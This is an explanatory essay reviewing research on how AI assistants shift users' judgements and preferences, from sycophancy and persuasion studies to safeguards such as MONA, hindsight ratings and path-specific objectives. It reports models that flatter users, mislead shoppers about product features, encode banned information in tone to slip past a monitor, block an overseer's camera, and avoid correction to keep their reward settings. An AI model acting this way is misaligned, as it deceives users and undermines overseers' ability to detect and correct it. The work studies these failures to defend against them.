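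Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a copy after every major stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each copy. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The scores had already reached at least 92% of their level after preference training by the end of the previous stage, in which a model imitates example answers.

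The biggest increase from a single later stage came from rewarding answers that a program could check, not from training on preferences. OLMo 3's tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in this final round of training.

Given these results, we can't safely infer that ratings taught a chatbot to flatter just because it flatters. The results don't contradict the experiments of Wen and Williams, which compared models before and after training on a reward that people's weaknesses had shaped. Yang and colleagues also didn't test what happens when a company trains a product on its own users' thumbs-ups, as OpenAI did. Most likely, models pick up much of their sycophancy from the text they imitate, and ratings can add to it, sometimes sharply, depending on who gives them and how much weight they receive.

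### Misled by ratings that nobody influenced

Ratings can also reinforce a bad habit when the raters judge well. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this happens when the habit appears mostly in the better answers. Suppose an assistant's best answers all mention one brand of running shoe and its worst answers never do. Raters who care only about quality will keep picking answers that mention the shoe, and the reward model may learn to give higher scores for the brand name itself.

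The researchers built such a model from Qwen2.5-7B, using the word "AI" in place of a brand. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", about half of the model's answers were good and used the word, and the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. With human raters, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

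When two answers had similar content, the judge, GPT-4.1, chose the one without the word 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on the rankings scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of such matched pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19.4% to 100%. Choosing the best of several answers also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a drive for self-preservation.

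In a causal diagram, the path that earns the reward runs from the answer through its quality to the rating, and it doesn't need to pass through a change in the rater. Flattery is different, because the same editing advice gets a higher rating once the assistant adds praise. In this case, adding the word to the same advice would, if anything, lower the rating. The two problems also need different fixes. More time might have helped Wen and colleagues' evaluators catch a false argument, but Hahm's raters had already picked the better answer.

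The bias did not grow when answers with and without the word were about equally good, so its growth depended on the link with quality. Even when the biased answers were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. Reward models from elsewhere, which penalized the word, did not solve the problem because they also favored the better answers, which tended to contain it. Three reward models designed to resist this kind of error also failed. With each one, either the bias took over or much of the improvement in quality was lost.

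Hahm and colleagues created the link between bias and quality on purpose and leave open whether ordinary training produces one. The comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied could plausibly contain such a link. Users are often right, so good answers often agree with them, and a reward model that learns from those answers may come to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

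## How to tell a shifted judgement from a changed preference

Hahm's raters picked the better answer and nothing had swayed them, but training still went wrong. When an answer does sway a rater, we can't tell from the higher rating whether the answer changed only that judgement or also what the person wants. That depends on how we distinguish the two, which also affects what an experiment has to measure.

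### Why one rating fits two descriptions

A user who gives a false booking confirmation a high rating still wants a real booking, so Williams and colleagues had reason to call their result gaming rather than tampering. They conceded, however, that the mathematics is consistent with either description.

The reason is that we can divide up the causes of a rating in more than one way. Suppose a rating depends on three things:

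rating = f(answer, mood, taste)

The novelist rates the flattering answer 6 in a neutral mood and 8 in a good one. We could say that the scoring rule *f* stays the same and flattery raises the rating by improving the novelist's mood, which is one of the rule's inputs. Or we could say that the rule for turning answers into ratings has changed, since the same answer now gets two more points. Both descriptions fit the ratings, so to choose between them we have to decide whether mood is part of the person's standard or part of the conditions in which they apply it.

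Carroll and colleagues prove that we can restate any problem with several reward functions as an ordinary problem with one, once somebody has decided how to score a whole history of events, including the person's changing cognitive states. In the restated problem, the state of the world includes everything that has happened so far, and the system gets no reward until the last step, when it receives the score for the entire history. So whether a person's reward function "changed" depends partly on how we choose to write down the problem.

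Carroll and colleagues include mood and belief in θ, their symbol for the cognitive state, because nobody has a reliable way to filter out the effects of either. They define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would produce if used to learn how the person would judge things now. Such techniques infer what people value from their choices and ratings, so they also pick up anything else that affects those choices. A technique may infer from clicks that people like misleading headlines, or from a beginner's chess moves that the beginner is trying to lose. If someone who has just eaten breakfast turns down a second one, it may record a change in what they value. Carroll and colleagues think that such changes, and changes that come only from new beliefs, generally shouldn't count as changes in the reward function.

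### The case for keeping them apart

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued for treating tastes as stable. They explained changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and the skills people build through experience. On this view, someone who listens to more and more classical music has become better at enjoying it but has the same underlying tastes. An assistant that supplies admiration at any hour has likewise made admiration easier to get, so the novelist may seek more of it without any change of taste. The approach makes researchers look for a cause they can check before they conclude that someone's tastes have changed. It is also hard to refute, because an inventive economist can explain almost any new habit this way.

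In 2013 work cited by Carroll and colleagues, Franz Dietrich and Christian List offer a more flexible distinction between derived and fundamental preferences. A derived preference depends on what a person believes an option will bring, while a fundamental preference is for the outcome itself. If the novelist wants to send chapter one to agents, that preference derives from a wish to publish a good book and a belief that the chapter is ready. A novelist who learns that the chapter isn't ready will no longer want to send it, but will still want to publish a good book. Franklin and colleagues draw a similar line in psychological terms, between mental states that describe the world and those directed at bringing something about in it.

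The objection is that nobody can tell a shifted judgement from a changed preference by observation alone. Franklin and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed formally that behaviour can't reveal both what people prefer and how rational they are unless the observer makes normative assumptions. If somebody eats a doughnut after promising not to, their behaviour could mean that they wanted the doughnut and acted sensibly, or that they wanted to be healthy and gave in.

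A common approach is to ask what the person would want with full information, no pressure and plenty of time to think. Franklin and colleagues reply that favouring these conditions is itself a preference about preferences, and that some people feel their true wishes emerge in emotional moments rather than calm ones. Carroll and colleagues add that separating out beliefs also involves a choice. A system that is still rewarded according to what the person believes can gain by deceiving them. To prevent that, somebody has to decide that the judgement the person would make with correct beliefs is the one that counts.

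The objection is sound, but researchers can limit the problem by stating their choice in advance and letting others try a different one. A reasonable rule is that someone's preferences have changed if they still choose differently than they otherwise would have, even after any passing mood has worn off and they have corrected any false beliefs about the matter. Under this rule, the novelist who merely thinks the chapter is finished has not changed preferences, but one who has learned to enjoy tough editing has. The rule also counts new habits as preferences, which not everyone will accept.

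### Four tests, and what each can miss

Suppose the novelist has used the assistant for a month. An editor offers blunt notes on chapter one, and the novelist declines them, preferring more praise. The reason could be a passing good mood, a false belief that the chapter is finished, or a new preference for admiration. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation.

| Test | Passing mood | Lasting false belief | New taste for admiration |
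|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the notes again a month later | Accepts | Declines | Declines |
| Offer them after revealing the flattery and the chapter's real faults | Probably accepts | Accepts, if the writer believes the correction | Declines |
| Offer blunt notes on an office presentation | May decline until the mood passes | Accepts | Declines |
| Compare with similar writers a month later who never used the assistant | No difference | Declines more often | Declines more often |

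Two of the four tests can't distinguish the novelist's false belief from a new taste. A month later the novelist still declines the notes and differs from writers who never used the assistant, but wants the same thing as before, a good book that somebody will publish. An experiment with a control group and a follow-up can therefore show that a system had a lasting influence without showing that it changed anyone's preferences. Most of the studies of real people have this design.

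A delay is good at screening out moods, but it has weaknesses beyond its inability to detect a false belief. People may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. A preference can also change temporarily, so the result may depend on when the researcher asks. The people who return for the follow-up may not be typical. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of methods for studying people's use of AI over time, lists dropout among the weaknesses of controlled trials, along with the effects of being observed and the fact that trials typically last only weeks.

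Disclosure should expose a false belief if the novelist accepts the correction, but some people won't accept it, and others will say whatever they think the researcher wants to hear. Disclosure can also miss a real change of preference if learning how the taste arose puts the novelist off it. There is little evidence on how well disclosure works. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, mention an earlier study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite contrary evidence that a model persuaded people less if they saw it as biased. A warning beforehand also differs from an explanation given after the influence has had its effect.

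The office presentation is an example of a choice on an unrelated item, which separates a general taste for admiration from a belief about one chapter. This test misses a changed preference if the taste is narrow, so that the novelist wants praise for fiction and criticism for everything else. It also wrongly suggests a changed preference if the belief is broad. A month of compliments could convince someone that they are talented at whatever they do, and they would then see no need for notes on the presentation either.

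Only the comparison with people who had no contact with the system, which serves as the inaction baseline, can show that the system caused the change. Suppose the share of users who decline blunt notes rises from 30% to 50% over the month. If the share also rises from 30% to 42% among similar writers without the assistant, perhaps because many of them are finishing their drafts, the assistant accounts for only 8 of the 20 points.

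Researchers often compare two versions of an assistant with each other rather than with an untreated group, which cancels out any effects the versions share. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised models, several effects grew from session to session by similar amounts in every group. For example, participants felt closer to the model and told it more about themselves. Comparing the groups would hide that growth, and without an untreated group we can't tell how much of it came from the model and how much from taking part in a study.

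### What remains of a persuasive conversation

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) was an early demonstration that a recommender system can influence the ratings it learns from. People rated television programmes and jokes after seeing a rating that the system had supposedly predicted for them. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the predictions, and people's own ratings moved in the same direction. Although the title refers to preferences, ratings given on the spot are evidence only of momentary influence. That influence is still a problem for training, because a recommender that learns from such ratings is partly learning from its own predictions.

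Experiments on chatbots more often include a follow-up. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had models argue for assigned political positions with UK adults. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 against professional fundraisers. In a side test within a larger study, Velez and colleagues told an assistant to speak well of social media to some users and give others a balanced view. Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued that a questionable act, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative, was either more or less immoral than the participant had first thought. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a conversation meant to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong.

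| Experiment | People | Measure | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | UK adults | Political attitudes | About 10 points | 36–42% of the immediate effect after a month |
| Velez and colleagues, side test | 2,922 at first, 2,504 later | Attitudes to social media | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans*, fundraising | 2,888 | Donations | Larger donations | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
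| Teng and colleagues, towards leniency | 53 at first, 47 later | Moral judgements on a nine-point scale | Fell from 7.48 to 6.98 | 6.81 after about two weeks |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | 400 | Intellectual humility | 0.187 more than controls | 0.187 more after two weeks |

(The ten points in the top row follow from two of the paper's figures: a conversation with GPT-4o moved attitudes 2.94 points further than a written message from it, and this made it 41% more persuasive.)

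Part of the effect usually survives for weeks, but the share varies widely. In the other experiments on AI and human persuaders, only 14% of the AI's effect remained when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. The humility effect didn't shrink at all, and it is a lasting influence that many people would welcome.

These studies mostly measured attitudes, which combine beliefs with preferences. Someone may come to support a policy because they now think it works, while still caring about the same things as before. Dietrich and List would call this a change in a derived preference. Such changes seem likely to explain much of the political persuasion, since the most persuasive conversations are long and dense with information, as Velez and colleagues point out. Other trials measure beliefs directly, and Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine such trials in which conversations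 with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

Of the five measures in the table, only donations record a choice with a cost, so they come closest to testing preference. The effect on donations had disappeared, or had become too small to detect, by the time people faced a new decision about 4.5 months later. But the experiment was designed to win a single donation, and a system that talked to the same people every day might have a more lasting effect.

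Teng and colleagues make the strongest claim, that a short chat can alter people's moral values, but their data support only the narrower claim that it can shift judgements of particular scenarios for at least two weeks. Participants, most of them around 23, rated the same scenarios three times. The judgements that the chatbot had pushed towards leniency were still lower at the two-week follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the chat and was 4.67 at the follow-up. They say that the effects grew stronger over time, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either case.

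The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Extreme first ratings tend to drift back towards the middle, so some movement in the chatbot's direction was likely even without its arguments. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. They also asked how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, which is close to a test on a different item, and found no consistent change. A general shift in moral values would probably have changed those answers too.

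### Persuasion in everyday use

In all of these experiments, someone other than the user chose the topic. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when users choose it. They built an assistant and had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

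Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the quiet arguments would have moved about 1 voter in 100, and the open conversation would have moved 21 in 100. Velez and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how rarely and briefly the subject came up in the quiet group, where four in ten people never encountered it.

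Timing probably contributed too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, so the figure includes any effect that would have faded within a week. People in the quiet group might have last read about basic income a month earlier. In that group, the effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. This suggests fading, although people with recent openings may have differed from the rest in other ways. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over the eight weeks.

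Velez and colleagues had a publicly available reward model score replies to 437 opening messages, and it scored quietly persuasive replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive ones. Training on ratings like these would discourage open persuasion, which had by far the larger effect on attitudes. But even with the quiet version, users were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to go on using it.

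### Assistants that flatter and befriend

Training could reward a chatbot for changing what people want from it, because that change will affect how they rate it. Experiments on flattering and friendly assistants come closer to this mechanism than experiments on people's views of basic income, since a change in those views will rarely affect how they rate a chatbot.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) first studied single conversations in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. When 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o, those with the sycophantic version felt considerably more validated (by 0.73 standard deviations) but no better informed. In another experiment, with 592 people, chatting with the sycophantic version led people to expect that a friend, relative or partner would take slightly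 more effort to understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations).

The researchers then followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those who had an AI talked with it twelve times. People generally remained more inclined to take a personal problem to friends and family than to the AI, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic version also reported less satisfaction with real-life social contact (5.51 versus 5.70), though they spent just as much time with other people.

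Where someone would go for advice is a preference, or at least a stated one, so this is among the more direct evidence that flattery can change what people want. Still, the difference appeared early and then persisted, which isn't the pattern we would expect from a taste that grows with every compliment. The last measurement came as the three weeks ended, so we don't know whether the difference outlived the conversations. The study also had a group with no AI at all, but its main results compare the sycophantic version with the neutral one. And the preference may derive from a belief. Statistically, the users' view that the conversations were helpful accounted for 48% of the shift, and their sense that the AI understood them accounted for 59%. (The two overlap, which is why they add up to more than 100%.)

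In their final experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an assistant for three exchanges each, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was the choice of 54.6%. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. If most people prefer a flattering assistant after a few minutes, a user who still prefers one after a year may not have changed.

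Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) separate immediate ratings from what people want later most clearly, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open Meta model to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user, to varying degrees. For four weeks, 2,028 adults in the UK each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, and rated how engaging and likeable it was after each conversation.

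At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, partly because users of the colder versions had come to find them more engaging. But at the end of the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions reported a stronger wish for future AI companionship, by 5.83 points after adjusting for what they wanted at the start. They were also sadder when conversations ended, by 6.04 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, which also happens in some addictions. Across all versions, 23% of users came to like their AI less and want it more.

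Someone who tracked only the ratings in this experiment would have concluded that the influence was wearing off, so repeated ratings are a poor substitute for asking people what they want. The result also complicates the idea that a system gains by changing people's preferences, since these users wanted more companionship but rated the relationship-seeking versions less favourably over time. A company that trained on return visits might reward those versions for increasing the desire for companionship, while one that trained on fresh ratings would reward them less as the weeks went by.

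Nobody knows how long the wish for companionship lasts, because the researchers measured it when the four weeks ended. They also surveyed a separate group of 1,506 people a month after a single conversation, and found that the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference. This suggests that the change takes repeated contact. But Kirk and colleagues didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so other differences between the groups could partly explain the result. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people were also 4.93 points more inclined to think that AI really is conscious. The wish for companionship could partly come from that belief, but the researchers didn't test this by correcting the belief and then asking about companionship again.

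*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who already used AI stopped for two weeks. A follow-up of 442 people two weeks after the break ended found that those who had stopped still reported using AI less than the control group did, and were still less lonely. If their earlier use had reflected a fixed preference, we would expect them to have returned to it once they could. Perhaps the break weakened a habit, but they may also have learned that they managed well without AI, which would be a change of belief. Existing users who take a break also differ from people who never started.

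### Ratings and regret in real conversations

Experimenters can ask people the same question twice, but records of real conversations usually contain only one rating and whatever the user said next. Sharma and colleagues searched more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, which users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, for remarks showing that harm had already happened. Conversations where a user had visibly adopted a false belief were still more likely than average to have a thumbs-up. A thumbs-up was much less likely than average when a user had gone against their own values by acting on the assistant's words or adopting its value judgements.

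The low ratings in the second case partly reflect the method, because the researchers often identified such cases by an expression of regret. The contrast is still informative, because people marked the conversation down if they had realised that something was wrong but not if they were still mistaken.

Users gave one rating for a whole conversation, so Sharma and colleagues could not compare the same person's ratings before and after reflection. They could detect regret only if the user voiced it in that conversation. A direct test would show people the same conversation some weeks later and ask them to rate it again. Researchers could then explain how the assistant had influenced them and ask for a third rating, which would reflect both the delay and the explanation.

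Regret is a poor way to detect changed preferences, because people regret an action when it conflicts with what they want now. A novelist who has come to want admiration has no reason to regret the answers that made them want it. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret. The researchers found no case in which a user had clearly taken on a value judgement at odds with their own values, but they warn that this isn't evidence that it doesn't happen, since a person can drift away from their values for years without noticing.

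## Safeguards and which kind of influence each one removes

People who drift away from their values without noticing won't complain about it, so developers can't wait for complaints before correcting a system that changes its users. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data, which worked only partly for Williams and colleagues, has a similar weakness, because somebody has to recognise the harm. Other safeguards try to remove the reward for influence even when nobody recognises it. Influence can earn reward by two routes:

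- answer → state of the person → rating of that answer
- answer → state of the person → ratings of later answers

Most safeguards remove a causal link in one of these routes or change whose judgement counts as the rating. A safeguard that works on one route may not affect the other.

### Cutting the link to later ratings

Single-step training removes the second route, but it also stops a system from learning anything whose benefit comes later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the short horizon and recover some of the benefit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training still maximises the reward of one step, but that reward now has two parts:

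r = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or another AI system, and must judge the action without seeing its consequences.

The tired Diana scores a nudge to exercise 110 points below being left alone, so a system with single-step training would leave her alone. If the overseer gives the nudge more than 110 points of approval, nudging her becomes the better action. Bob's scores are the same as Diana's, but if the overseer gives no approval to converting him, the system leaves him alone. Approval can distinguish two cases with the same ratings, provided the overseer has good judgement. An overseer who cares mainly about how often people return might approve of converting Bob.

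Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered little of the problem. Ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward for later passing them, so the model learned to write very easy ones. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

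In the second setting, the model summarised each loan application, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances warmly for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

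The third was a small grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera's view and push in two blocks for twice the reward, but it didn't learn to do this with a horizon of one.

None of these experiments changed a person, but the loan summaries come close because an early output altered the next reader's judgement and the benefit came a step later. MONA removed the reward for this. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained with MONA has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, but still has one on the current approval. They give sycophancy as an example of a problem MONA can't fix. MONA may even add a target for sycophancy, since an answer can now earn reward by flattering the overseer as well as the user.

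MONA also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. The paper's example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts thought was a blunder until the game was over. In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the AI systems of that time because they expected monitoring to catch most problems.

### Rating the answer after its consequences

If flattery works by putting people in a good mood, one remedy is to ask for the rating after the mood has passed. A later rating can also reflect what happened when the person acted on the answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *RLHS*, which stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.

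An answer can be valued by foresight or by hindsight. The foresight value is what a person expects to gain, given what they believe after the conversation. The hindsight value uses an estimate of what the person will actually gain, which comes from a model of the world that the conversation can't affect. A chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value, but not the hindsight value, by making someone too optimistic. This holds even if the model of the world contains errors, because those errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

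The main test was a simulated shop. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot which of three products had it. The true value of the visit was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. When the simulated customer rated the conversation immediately, training steadily raised satisfaction while the true value fell below zero. One model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the conversation, satisfaction and true value rose together.

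The researchers then had 200 people use the trained chatbots and rate them twice, before and after learning whether the purchase met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

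The misleading chatbot looked slightly better on immediate ratings alone. This is strong evidence that later ratings can remove the reward for one kind of momentary influence, which is giving the user a false belief that the outcome later corrects.

Delaying the rating removes the reward for influence that wears off in the meantime, but not for influence that lasts. Suppose the novelist would rate the honest answer 7 at any time and the flattering answer 8 on the day. A month later, they would rate the flattering answer 6 if the flattery only affected their mood, but still 8 if they had acquired a taste for admiration.

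Delaying the rating can even create an incentive to flatter. If flattery added only half a point on the day but two points a month later, because the novelist had come to like it more, an immediate rating would favour honesty by 7 to 6.5, and a rating a month later would favour flattery by 8 to 7. The horizon is one step in both cases, but a longer step gives an answer more time to change the person who will judge it.

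Simulated hindsight avoids this problem because the simulated customers' preferences can't change. Liang and colleagues treat preferences as fixed in their mathematics, and in the shop the scenario sets each customer's requirement, so no sales talk could make a customer stop caring about 8K resolution. The experiments therefore can't test how a delay affects a change in preference, and a company that surveyed real customers a month later would not have the same protection.

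MONA and hindsight also conflict, because hindsight relies on outcomes and Farquhar and colleagues insist that approval must not depend on them. They tested what happens when it does. In the loan setting, they had a frozen copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, then used the result as approval for the summary. The summary writer learned to sway the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Judging by outcomes helps to expose a false claim about a television, but it also rewards any hidden way of getting a good outcome, including changing the person who produces it. A designer has to decide which danger is greater in a given product.

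### Scoring answers from an uninfluenced viewpoint

Another approach keeps the outcomes and changes whose standards apply to them. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld of Everitt and Hutter, whose reward function favours rocks by mistake, an ordinary agent gains by tampering because the altered settings Θ_t score what it does afterwards. Under current-reward-function optimisation, an agent choosing at time *k* scores every future state with the settings it has at that moment:

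R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

Changing the settings no longer makes a future state score higher. But the agent's later choices will follow whatever settings are in force at the time, and the agent can treat this fact in two ways when it plans.

If the agent takes into account that the user would correct its settings, it will protect them by avoiding the user, and it goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though its present settings would govern all its later choices, it has no reason to avoid or seek a correction. The user stands on its way to the rocks and corrects it as it passes, so it then collects diamonds, as intended.

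The difference between these two versions matters a great deal for people. A protective assistant, unlike an indifferent one, would have a reason to steer the novelist away from a writing class, because the class could change what the novelist asks for next. Both versions score an answer by the standards the person held before receiving it, so flattery would earn 6 and honesty 7.

Counterfactual reward functions score outcomes by the standards the person would have had if the system had followed some harmless policy. In the gridworld, that policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent works out that the user would then have set the rewards for diamonds, so it collects diamonds whatever the actual settings are and gains nothing by stepping on the tiles. For the novelist, the harmless policy might be an assistant that never gives praise, and the designers could estimate the resulting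 standards from similar writers who used one.

This leaves the agent with an incentive to find out the counterfactual standards. Everitt and Hutter note that this is usually welcome but could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. If the assistant's good advice improves the novelist's standards, the reward still depends on the old ones.

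The guarantees rest on assumptions that suit software better than people. One is that the settings of the reward function don't directly affect the rest of the world. A person's preferences do, since a novelist who wants admiration writes different messages and visits different editors than one who doesn't. An agent could therefore gain by changing a person's preferences to influence what the person does, even if the changed preferences are never used to score anything.

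### Clicks predicted from the original opinions

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to their content recommender. Its reward is the number of clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than the number of real clicks. In the diagram, the posts still affect the user's opinions, but no arrow runs from the influenced opinions to the reward. The recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive on opinions, but it still gets more reward by choosing posts that suit the user.

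Whether this safeguard works depends on the predictor's training data. Suppose engineers train the predictor on logs of whole sessions from Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation and give it the sequence of posts so far as input. It will learn that left-wing users click more on left-wing articles after a run of right-wing ones, and a recommender that maximises its predictions will polarise those users to increase predicted clicks, just as it did to increase real ones. The diagram doesn't show how the predictor was trained, so it looks the same whether or not the safeguard works.

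A recommender is still adapting to its influence on people if the whole procedure, including the training of the predictor, would produce a different recommender for users whose opinions never shift. Everitt and colleagues recognise this danger and say the model must predict what the original user would click. They suggest training it on posts that users saw individually. Even then, if a company keeps updating the model with recent data, data from influenced users will gradually replace data from the original users.

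### Whether a frozen reward model qualifies

The reward model in RLHF usually stays fixed while the assistant learns, so it looks like a viewpoint the assistant has not influenced. If a year of flattery made a user a more generous rater, the reward model's scores would not change, and the assistant would get no reward for that effect, at least until the company collected new ratings and trained a new model.

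But the reward model learned from raters who had already read the answers, so freezing it preserves any effect flattery had on their scores. The frozen model reflects the raters' judgment after the momentary influence rather than before it.

Collecting ratings before the influence happens is harder for text than for news topics. We can ask someone which topics they like without showing them an article, but nobody can judge a chapter critique without reading it, which is when the influence happens. Raters could write down what a good answer must contain before they see any. Strangers could also rate the answer, since praise for the novelist's prose doesn't flatter them, though a confident false argument may still persuade them. Both measures reduce the influence on raters, but the raters still judge the answer after reading it.

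### Leaving one path out of the reward

The safeguards so far are meant to provide a better judge. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead keep the existing reward and subtract the part that comes from the agent's effect on the person.

They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example. The designer chooses a default action ā, and training then gives an action *a* the expected value of

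U(a, Z_ā)

Here *U* is the total reward and Z_ā is the delicate state as it would have been under the default action. Everything else responds to *a* as usual. This is the nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive, used here as a training objective. If the novelist's mood is the delicate state and honesty is the default, the flattering answer scores 6 and the honest one 7. If flattery is the default, both scores rise by two points, so the honest answer still scores higher.

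The objective removes the reward for changing the delicate state but doesn't reward keeping it fixed. In a small example from the paper, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path gives a reward of 10 but someone is standing on it, and a long path gives a reward of 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state, the agent takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river, even because the agent pushed them in while taking a random action, the agent takes the short path. An assistant trained like this would not try to encourage a taste for admiration in a user, but it would serve that taste once it existed, even if its own earlier answers had created it by accident.

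The objective is hard to calculate when there is more than one step. For a single step, an experimenter could in principle record people's moods after the default answer, then show the other answer to people in those moods. Over several steps, something the answer changes can affect the reward by both kinds of path. If an answer gets the novelist to rewrite the chapter, the new chapter leads to better discussions, which should count, but it also makes the writer proud, which should not. We would need the later ratings of a novelist who has the new chapter to discuss but feels only the pride that goes with the old one. In any experiment, the novelist has either the new chapter and its pride or the old chapter and its pride, so no amount of data from real users can settle the value. A simulation can, given further assumptions about how people respond.

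Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence users' loyalty to the service. They changed only the score used to select between recommenders, so that it no longer counted clicks gained by shifting interests. Over 100 runs, interests drifted less than with the ordinary score, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Context swapping led to more drift in the end.

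The interests still drifted because simulated users always become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The researchers conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. Whether a person's taste for praise is as stable is an empirical question, and proving stability seems hard.

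### Asking about an answer that the system didn't give

In decoupled approval, the supervisor judges an action other than the one the system has just taken. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the policy produces two actions independently. The system carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training uses the answer to adjust only the action it asked about.

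The numbers in the novelist example show why this can work. Suppose flattery puts the novelist in a mood that adds two points to any rating they give afterwards.

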